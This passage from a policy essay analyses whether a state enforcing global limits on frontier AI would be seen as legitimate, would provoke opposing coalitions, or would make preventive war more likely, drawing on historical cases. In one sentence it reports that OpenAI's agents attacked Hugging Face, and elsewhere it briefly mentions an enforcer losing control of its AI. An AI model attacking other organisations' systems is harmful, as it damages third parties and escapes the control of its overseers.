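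Some reactions were milder. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without models with such weak safeguards. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks the US government may have wanted to stop Fable's release to everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. Anthropic's recent quarrel with the Pentagon made the government's motives harder to judge.

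The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France five days after the order. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Canada was in favour, but the meeting agreed on nothing binding (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Delegations also discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to the best American models (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). That would give allies a reason to cooperate, but Washington would decide who qualified as trusted.

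### What the order can tell us about an enforcer

The order was one state's restriction on access to two models. Unlike a global limit on development, it did not require any company to stop training stronger ones. Most of the anger was about losing access that Americans were supposed to keep. An equal cap would not cause that complaint, but an enforcer that exempted itself would, and for much longer than nineteen days.

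The episode suggests that agreeing about a danger is not enough to make one state's response legitimate. Regnier and Macron both accepted that the models were risky but still objected to Washington deciding alone. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that the order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute and America's partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and an enforcer would want such partners to confirm its findings.

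But the reactions are mostly words, several of them from politicians preparing for elections. The order made no demands on foreign governments, so nobody had to choose between obeying an American rule and facing consequences for refusing. The reactions are therefore weak evidence of whether those governments would admit American inspectors. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who thinks such unilateral control might give the United States more leverage at first but encourage allies to depend on it less.

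### China's charge of monopoly

Beijing has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese firms to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press. It was responding to American officials who had accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. Global Times called Amodei's September proposal, which combined a slowdown with continued chip controls, a "Cold War playbook".

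The charge is wrong about the present, since Chinese companies make models only months behind the American ones and give many of them away. It is more plausible as a prediction of what one-sided limits would do, because they would stop those companies from catching up. China also has an interest in making the charge, as it discredits controls that hurt Chinese industry, whether or not the controls are justified.

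Chinese officials acknowledge the dangers. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could help attackers exploit security flaws in China's critical infrastructure. To him, a regime that let those companies build stronger models while stopping Chinese companies from doing so would increase the threat. Beijing might therefore accept the case for limits but still regard the United States as the wrong state to enforce them. An equal cap with Chinese inspectors in American data centres would answer most of the monopoly charge, although it would leave the United States with far more chips.

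### Whether force would be enough

A strong enough state might not need anyone's approval. Anthropic thought the June order was unjustified but obeyed it the same evening. Europe would find it hard to resist similar pressure, since the European Union relies on outsiders for more than 80% of its technology, according to figures Nolan cites. A reader commenting on Shamir's article points out that hosting the data centres would not help much, because an American company has to obey Washington wherever its machines are.

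Sanctions on Iran are stronger evidence for this view. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, European governments objected and forbade their companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. The French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway, because losing access to the American financial system would have cost them more than leaving. A European payment system meant to keep trade with Iran going completed one transaction before it closed.

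However, frightening the companies did not make Iran obey. The agreement had capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67% and given inspectors wide access. By 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade, and had restricted inspectors' access. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it suspended cooperation with inspectors altogether. Coercion reduced Iran's trade but left outsiders knowing less about its nuclear programme.

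Force can also sometimes compel a state to admit inspectors. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to admit United Nations inspectors under threat of further attack. The inspectors learned from foreign suppliers' records that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, the inspectors had a Security Council mandate, and the records came from countries that chose to help.

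Coercion is probably enough to deny a state chips and money, especially when a few companies control the supply. It is much less reliable for finding out what a state is hiding. That could change if an enforcer's AI became so good at spying that it no longer needed other states to cooperate. Legitimacy would then matter less to the enforcer, while everyone else would have more reason to worry about its power.

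### What would settle the question

Researchers could ask officials in many countries to judge the same cap on frontier AI under different enforcers, such as the United States alone, the United States and China together, or an international agency. They could also vary whether the enforcer has to obey the cap. If officials cared whether the cap applied equally to everyone but not who enforced it, a dominant power could gain acceptance by obeying the cap itself.

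Behaviour would be better evidence. The five countries that the November chip rule singled out, including Malaysia and Brazil, already face American threats if they tolerate evasion. If their customs services volunteer useful leads about smuggling to American investigators, that would suggest more than fear. If they supply only what Washington demands, and less when the threats ease, fear or interest would more likely explain their cooperation.

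The hardest test of the enforcer's legitimacy would be a request that allies could refuse. The United States could ask Britain, France or Japan to let its inspectors into their data centres at short notice, first without offering the same access to its own and then with that offer. If they accepted only the second request, the obstacle would be the enforcer's exemption from inspection. If they accepted both, an unequal enforcer would have more legitimacy among its allies than the reactions of June 2026 suggest.

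## Whether other states would form coalitions against the enforcer

States that reject an enforcer's right to command can turn its inspectors away, build up their own strength, or join forces against it. International relations scholars call building up strength internal balancing and joining forces external balancing. Since the Soviet Union collapsed, they have argued about why other states have done so little of either against the United States.

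### Four predictions

Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) expects weaker states to balance against any dominant power eventually, as European states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Good behaviour doesn't prevent this, because other states worry about what the dominant power will do later. Waltz concedes that his theory cannot predict when balancing will happen, and that a dominant power can suppress it, as he thinks the United States did in Europe through NATO. On this view, other states would eventually oppose even an enforcer that obeyed its own cap, because its next government might not obey it.

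Walt thinks states respond to threats, which depend on distance and apparent intentions as well as power. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, but most medium-sized powers sided with it because the Soviet Union had an army nearby and seemed to want their territory. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Walt, 2026), a magazine column from January, he argues that President Trump's designs on Canada and Greenland have started to push friendly states away. An AI enforcer would therefore provoke much more resistance if it exempted itself or used inspections to win trade disputes. Distance would reassure other states less than it used to, because an enforcer can switch off a model or hack a network from anywhere.

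Wohlforth (1999) argues in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that a world with one dominant power can be lasting and peaceful. If the leader is far enough ahead, states that oppose it sacrifice a great deal and achieve nothing. Geography also makes a coalition against the United States less likely, because it has an ocean on each side, whereas the great coalitions of the past formed against states in the middle of a continent. If the same reasoning applies to AI, opposition would be most likely early on, while the enforcer's lead was still small enough to contest. The American lead in compute may already be large enough to discourage rivals, but its lead of several months in models is not.

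*Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape 2005) describes how states resist a dominant power without arms, using international institutions, trade and diplomacy to delay and frustrate it. They may turn to military balancing later. *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (Paul 2005) argues that the response was mild because no major power feared for its existence as a sovereign state. An AI enforcer could expect hostile votes, slow paperwork at customs and government contracts that exclude its companies. Such methods can work, but slowly. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long) traces how Latin American states campaigned from 1898 for a rule against military intervention, which the United States accepted without reservations in 1936.

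Some scholars doubt that soft balancing exists. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) examined the four leading examples, including opposition to the 2003 Iraq war and Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, and found that economic interests, regional security, disputes over particular policies and domestic politics explained them better than balancing did. An action counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. By that standard, a government that subsidises AI companies to create jobs is not balancing.

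### Ways to balance an AI enforcer

Withholding something the enforcer needs is one of the fastest ways for other states to resist it. In April 2025, during a trade war, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory the next month for lack of magnets, and in July the United States lifted a new ban on selling chip-design software to China as part of a truce. American allies also have choke points in lithography, memory and chip materials. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that no export controls on frontier AI can work without the cooperation of the countries that hold these choke points.

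If a country withheld supplies, the enforcer would respond by finding other suppliers and extending its own law. American rules already cover some foreign machines that use American technology. A country may therefore be able to use its leverage only once, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance.

A company can openly release a finished model in a day. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on closed American models prevented Hugging Face from using them to defend itself, so it used an open Chinese model. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive described this to the United Nations Security Council. The enforcer would try to prevent the release of open models, but if one were released anyway, the enforcer could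 run more copies of it because it would have more chips.

If the United States were the enforcer, other states could ally with China, and they could sign an agreement within months. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China can offer members open models and diplomatic support, but few chips. Walt's theory also suggests that Japan, South Korea and India would fear China more than the United States, because China is closer. If China were the enforcer, its neighbours would have an obvious alternative partner in the United States, which has several times as much compute.

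Several rich countries could pool their compute to train a frontier model. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expect the leading training run of 2028 to cost about $6.6 billion and its cluster about $20.6 billion. A group of governments could afford that, although staying at the frontier would require new clusters and constant research. Building would take two to four years, and the enforcer could stop it by refusing to sell the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) mentions such a refusal as an option against projects that threaten the American lead in computing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that countries stockpile chips in advance.

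Making chips at home would end a coalition's reliance on imported ones, but it takes longer than the other options. China set up a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. In August 2023, ten months after the United States tightened its controls, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. But China's output of AI chips is still small. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do much better together, since they already produce most of the machines, materials and chips. The enforcer could withhold American design software and parts, and make new chip factories subject to inspection.

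States could form a coalition against the enforcer by running a secret AI project together. In November 1957 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to work together on nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted American protection. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement the next year because he wanted a purely French bomb. An AI project could move much faster. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips and could on paper reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about half a day. Partners could therefore break a low cap almost immediately, but they would need far more chips to match an enforcer that had exempted itself. Every partner is also another possible source of leaks, and the enforcer could pay one to inform on the rest.

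### What states have done since 2025

In February 2025 the European Union announced InvestAI, a programme that aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. It has also proposed a law that would let public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services. The domestic intelligence agencies of France and Germany have both replaced the American data company Palantir with a European supplier. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, describes similar efforts to build national AI in Canada, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

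Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. It will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so American export controls could still stop it. Epoch AI listed eight notable models from South Korea for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

Analysts have also proposed a "third stack" of chips, data centres and models that would not depend on either superpower. The most ambitious version is in *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026). Leicht doubts that it will happen, but guesses that it would need about 3 million advanced chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. No government has adopted the plan.

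| Project or spender | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | More than $700 billion | Expected in 2026 | Brookings |
| Chinese AI infrastructure | Nearly $100 billion | Expected in 2025 | Abecassis and colleagues |
| European gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money, about $35 billion in all | Bidding opened in July 2026, first sites due around mid-2028 | Brookings |
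| Leicht's middle-power project | About $500 billion | Four years, proposal only | Leicht |

The five American companies spend as much as the whole gigafactory programme in about 18 days. This comparison overstates the gap in research, because the companies also need chips to serve their customers. Leicht's project, which he compares with the expansion planned by a single American AI company, would still cost $125 billion a year, more than three times the whole gigafactory programme. Spending is also an imperfect guide to results. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, although reported private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $286 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure omits much state funding.

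Little of this spending looks like balancing by Brooks and Wohlforth's standard. The European programme began 16 months before the June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's models. When the Commission opened the bidding seven weeks after the order, it offered half as much public money as the original gigafactory target. In late June the EU also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) expressed hope that the United States would take part in a European-led alternative.

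These governments seem to want protection against being cut off, without opposing the United States. Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* calls this "leash-slipping", in which a state builds enough strength to act independently of the dominant power, though it does not expect that power to attack it. An enforcer could still find this threatening, because a data centre built as insurance could also be used to train a forbidden model. Global limits would outlaw some projects that are legal today.

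### Why a coalition might fail

A coalition has to stop its members from leaving and from using its results without paying. Suppose eight countries plan Leicht's $500 billion project, and each values the resulting AI at $100 billion. Each would pay $62.5 billion, for a net gain of $37.5 billion. If the enforcer offers one country a deal worth slightly more than that gain, the country will leave. The other seven must then pay about $71 billion each, so the next will leave for a deal worth about $29 billion, and the one after that for about $17 billion. The remaining five would each have to pay $100 billion, which leaves them no net gain, and the project collapses. Deals worth about $83 billion would have ended a project with a net value of $300 billion.

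The benefits in this example are invented, but Leicht expects the United States to try something similar, for instance by offering Britain data centres and exemptions from export controls. He would make members irrevocably commit most of the money at the start. A country that had already paid would lose the full $100 billion by leaving, so buying it off would cost much more. Brookings proposes giving each member access in proportion to its contribution, which would also discourage free riding.

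Dependence on American protection is harder to overcome. Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, although Japan's and South Korea's chip industries are among those a coalition would most need. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia likely members. Brookings expects Washington to threaten stricter chip licences, tougher cloud contract terms and semiconductor tariffs, and to use its military alliances to discourage countries from joining.

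The American government may already be discouraging alternatives. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that barred countries in Pax Silica from joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at China's new organisation, as Kazakhstan had joined both groups, but the wording could also cover a European one. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

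Possible coalition members also distrust each other. Waltz quotes a senior European diplomat: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." EU countries still compete to host data centres and to promote their own companies. Brookings contrasts Airbus, a single company with its own money and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little money, many participants and nobody responsible for a product. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

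Other states may prefer joining the enforcer to forming a coalition against it. If Washington gave its allies a real vote in the frontier training partnership that Belfield proposes, they would have much less reason to build a rival project. Countries outside the partnership, including China, would then face a larger bloc.

The enforcer's lead could also become too large to overcome before an alliance forms. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the point at which no coalition can catch up "escape velocity". It argues that would-be conquerors failed when their expansion slowed enough for enemies to combine. Napoleon took power in 1799. Austria and Prussia sent troops to help him invade Russia in 1812, and joined Russia and Britain against him only the following year.

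The first European gigafactories should open in about 18 months. If effective compute at the frontier keeps growing 15-fold a year, it will have grown about 58-fold by then, with larger training runs alone accounting for about 11-fold. A coalition that planned to match today's models would therefore be far behind when its facilities opened. It would do better if progress slowed, or if it could copy the leader's methods as quickly as Chinese companies have. One-sided enforcement would make copying harder, but it would also make the threat clearer, which on Walt's account should lead states to form a coalition sooner.

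### What would settle the question

Waltz and Walt disagree about how other states would respond if a future American administration became more considerate, for example by dropping its territorial claims and legally guaranteeing allies access to American models. If Europe and Canada kept funding their own frontier projects, Waltz would have the better explanation. If they cut the funding, that would suggest American behaviour had alarmed them more than American power, which would favour Walt's explanation.

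Wohlforth's view implies that opposition should fade as the American lead grows. Researchers could compare the American share of the world's compute each year with what other governments spend on chips that Washington cannot withhold. The lead is probably discouraging opposition if that spending falls as the American share rises, and provoking it if both rise.

If several governments put money they could not recover into a shared frontier project, that would be stronger evidence of a coalition against the enforcer than AI spending that would have made commercial sense anyway. So would a joint refusal by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to supply the enforcer. Either step would be expensive and would risk American retaliation, so a government would be unlikely to take it just to create jobs.

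## Whether enforcement makes preventive war more likely

Preventive war means fighting now to stop another state from becoming stronger later, whereas a state launches a pre-emptive strike because it expects an attack very soon. A state that can neither match the enforcer nor find enough allies in time might start a preventive war while it still has a chance.

Enforcing limits on frontier AI could lead to two kinds of preventive war. The enforcer might attack a state that was breaking the limits, before the forbidden system was ready. Or a rival might attack the enforcer, before the enforcer's lead in AI became permanent. The same theory explains why either government might choose war, but the historical evidence is mostly about attacks by the stronger side.

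### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that gives each about what it could get by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the commitment problem as one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength to demand more later, because nobody can hold it to the promise. The weakening state may therefore fight while its chances are still good.

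Suppose that an enforcer and a rival share a prize worth 1 each year, such as influence over trade and territory, and that both value each year's share at 0.9 of the previous year's. The whole future prize is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war decides who gets all of it. If the rival has a chance *p* of winning and loses *c* by fighting, war is worth 10*p* − *c* to it, or zero if that is negative.

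In peace, the rival can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year the enforcer will offer only enough to stop the rival from fighting, so peace after this year is worth 0.9 times next year's value of war. The table compares three cases with invented numbers.

| Cost of war to the rival | Rival's chance of winning now | Chance next year | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Rival's choice |
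|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | War |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

In the first case, a permanent deal giving the rival 0.35 of the prize every year would be worth 3.5 to the rival and 6.5 to the enforcer. Both would prefer this to war, which is worth 3 to the rival and 5 to the enforcer if the enforcer also loses 1 by fighting. But the rival knows that by next year the enforcer could take almost everything. In the third case the rival's strength falls just as much, but the losses from war are too large for fighting to be worthwhile. Nuclear weapons might increase the losses in this way.

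*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the rival may fight even if the enforcer does not use its full advantage. By fighting next year, the enforcer could get 8 (a 90% chance of 10, minus a cost of 1), so it cannot credibly promise to leave the rival more than 2. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the rival, which is less than the 3 it expects from war. In general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the amount peace would save.

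The risk of preventive war depends as much on how quickly the rival weakens as on how far. If the rival's chance of winning fell from 0.4 to 0.1 by 0.05 a year, it would do better to keep the peace in each of those six years. Limits that suddenly froze a rival's AI while the enforcer's kept improving would therefore be more dangerous than limits that took effect gradually. Limits that also applied to the enforcer would shift power much less.

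Fearon argues that a weakening state mainly fears the peace it will have to accept later, and may not expect an attack at all. He points out that the United States fought Iraq in 1991 partly to prevent one country from gaining too much control over the world's oil, though Iraq was never going to invade the United States. An American promise never to invade China would likewise not remove China's motive for preventive war if China expected the United States, as enforcer, to dictate its trade or the future of Taiwan.

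Libya shows why governments distrust promises that they will be safe if they disarm. In December 2003 it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and its relations with the West improved. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack.

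A dominant enforcer might solve the commitment problem between weaker states. If India and Pakistan each feared that the other would use AI to pull ahead, the enforcer could guarantee a limit on both. But no stronger state could make the enforcer keep its own promises.

### Where the model fits and what it leaves out

Germany's behaviour in 1914 partly fits the model. German leaders were willing to risk a general war because Russia's army was growing, and they expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans. Fearon thinks Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed it. However, the Germans hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

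Japan in 1941 is a closer parallel to a state facing an enforcer that denies it supplies. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years. Its naval planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American fleet to about 30% by 1944, because American shipyards were building much faster. Japan attacked in December, although several of its leaders doubted that it could win a long war.

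American chip controls have not provoked an attack like Japan's in 1941, which followed an American oil embargo. Losing the best chips slows a country's AI industry, but the embargo would have stopped Japan's navy. Global limits that shut down China's frontier training would be more severe than the chip controls but less severe than the embargo.

The model's simplicity leaves out several things that could make war more or less likely:

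- **Uncertainty.** Both governments in the example know each other's chances and costs. Real governments have to guess, and they have reasons to bluff. In 1914 Germany dismissed Russian warnings partly because it expected bluster.
- **Politics inside a state.** A leader who expects to lose power after a humiliating peace might choose a war that is bad for the country.
- **Rising states that attack.** Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War.
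- **Loss of control.** If a rival thinks the enforcer might lose control of its own AI, it has a reason to attack that no promise to share the prize would remove.
- **Limited attacks.** The model's war is all or nothing, but a state could instead hit a single data centre or power station.

Limited attacks could make war worthwhile even between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might strike data centres or chip factories with conventional or cyber weapons and expect the United States not to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If such an attack costs the rival 0.5 when it stays limited, and has a one-in-six chance of growing into a war that costs 3.5, the average cost is 1. That puts the rival back in the first row of the table, provided that the attack would protect its position as well as a full war would.

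### When the stronger state attacks first

The model implies that an enforcer would have a motive to attack a violator that is gaining strength. Suppose the enforcer has a 90% chance of defeating the violator now, but the violator's secret AI project would reduce that to 50% within a year. If war reduces the enforcer's payoff by 1, attacking now is worth 8, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Barnett thinks the threat of force or other pressure might be enough to manage a few states that refused to comply. He also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and an enforcer could mistake a stockpile for a secret project.

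After 1945 the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union before it could build many atomic bombs. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that Americans become "aggressors for peace". President Truman's government disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for similar remarks. A policy review in the spring of 1950 had already rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because bombing was unlikely to force the Soviet Union to surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require such a war, but by the mid-1950s his government had formally ruled it out.

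The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear sites. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet Union would help or at least not object, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk of an attack. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack that September, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In the model's terms, American officials did not expect their chances in a war to fall very far. An enforcer that believed AI would decide the balance of power would be less willing to wait.

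States have attacked nuclear programmes mainly when the target could not retaliate severely. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back at the time. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, with American support, because Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections.

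Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium, but it also convinced Saddam Hussein to pursue a bomb more seriously. His government moved the work into secret uranium enrichment plants, and its staff grew from a few hundred to several thousand. Inspectors discovered the scale of this programme only after the 1991 war. A strike can sometimes end a programme, though. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, but it had relied heavily on North Korean help and had much less nuclear industry than Iraq.

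The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a preventive war against a nuclear weapons programme that no longer existed. American investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War and the start of inspections. By the time American forces withdrew in 2011, nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died in the war and the violence that followed.

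An AI enforcer could easily accuse innocent data centres. Suppose that 5 out of 100 suspicious data centres are training forbidden models, and that the enforcer's spies correctly identify 90% of the guilty ones but wrongly accuse 10% of the innocent. They would accuse about 14 data centres, and about two thirds of those would be innocent.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. According to an early American intelligence assessment, they had delayed the programme by only a few months. The Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years.

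The attack's effect depended on what happened to Iran's enriched uranium as well as on the damage to buildings. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors, they could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a larger campaign that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Outsiders know less about how this campaign affected the nuclear programme, because inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment sites when it began and had no reliable count of what was left to destroy.

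The two governments went back to war eight months after a strike they had called a great success. That suggests attacks delay a determined state and may have to be repeated. If the enforcer had to strike once a year and each strike had a 5% chance of starting a wider war, the chance of a wider war within ten years would be about 40%.

Attacks on AI projects might have longer-lasting effects than attacks on nuclear programmes. Iran makes its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced chips, so an enforcer that also controlled chip exports could stop a violator from replacing its losses. A large data centre is also easier to destroy than a plant buried under a mountain, such as Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow.

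A strike could prevent a model from being trained, but it would accomplish much less after training. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The enforcer would therefore have to act early, when the evidence was weakest. A state that had survived one attack might also divide its chips among smaller hidden clusters, as Iraq hid its work after Osirak. Training would be slower, but inspectors and spies would have more trouble finding the clusters.

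### When a rival attacks the enforcer

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether a race for AGI could make states more willing to go to war. Burdette and Demelash, who wrote it, work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on security. After considering three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one.

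This finding suggests that the enforcer is more likely than its rival to start a preventive war. An enforcer that exempted itself from the limits would be protecting a monopoly, and its better AI would probably make attacking easier. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a more pessimistic post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that there is a "significant risk" of war before one state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

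Fearon himself thinks that nuclear weapons make such an attack unnecessary, as he explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. An enormous lead in wealth or conventional arms would not change that. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

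Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to end the protection that nuclear weapons provide, by disabling an opponent's weapons and stopping any that remain. Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried warheads at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to work without a realistic test. The target could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons near the attacker's territory. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

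If Fearon is right, China could fall far behind in AI and still be safe from conquest, which would put it in the third row of the table. He acknowledges that AI able to control the minds of selected people would change his conclusion. He also accepts that nuclear powers can still fight, especially over places both care about intensely, such as Taiwan.

Taiwan is also where a rival could most easily damage an American enforcer's AI industry, which depends on TSMC's factories there. A Chinese blockade would deny the United States new chips without an attack on American territory. But it would also cut off much of China's own supply and risk war with the United States, which could still use the chips it already had.

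A rival's belief that the enforcer could disarm it may matter more than whether the enforcer could. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that leaders might attack because they expected a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other. She suggests that fast, open progress might be safer than slow, secret progress. If she is right, limits that held every state just below AGI for decades could prolong the dangerous period, unless inspections gave rivals a clear view of each other's work.

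### The fear of being trampled

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call a rival's worst fear "trampling", meaning that the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage gained through AI to threaten another country's survival. They don't claim that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that foreign governments might believe it is and risk even nuclear war to prevent it.

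A rival's fear of being trampled depends on three beliefs: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose a Chinese leader gives the first a 50% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are true. The overall chance is then 12.5%. If greater confidence in American intentions lowers the third figure to 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%. Patell and Guest think such a change might be enough to prevent an attack, even if the rival remained suspicious. The rival might also wait if it expected to catch up later.

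One-sided limits would make preventive war harder to avoid. As the enforcer's lead grew, a rival would become more confident that the enforcer was close to a decisive advantage, and the rival would have less reason to wait before attacking if the limits were permanent.

Private companies can also alarm foreign governments. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human. These military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A rival might therefore blame the enforcing government for a company project that officials had not ordered or did not know about.

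Estimates of the risk of preventive war vary widely. Patell and Guest place supporters of deterrence by sabotage at the high end and Burdette's work at the low end. No state has yet gone to war to stop an AI project, so the disagreement is mostly about how leaders would react to a technology that doesn't exist.

### Why threats of sabotage are unstable

Deterrence by sabotage means threatening to attack a rival's AI project to prevent a bid for dominance. The threat works only until the project succeeds, so the state making it is under pressure to act before it is sure. Nuclear deterrence, which supporters hope to imitate, does not create this pressure, because a state with secure nuclear weapons can wait until after an attack to retaliate and so gains nothing by acting first.

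The pressure increases if the leader's AI also improves its defences, because a rival that could break into the leader's data centres this year might be unable to next year. The leader cannot credibly promise to leave them vulnerable, and this separate commitment problem gives the rival a reason to sabotage them while it still can.

Sabotage also tends to cause only short delays. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. A company whose training run was sabotaged could restart from a saved copy, unless the attack had also destroyed its chips.

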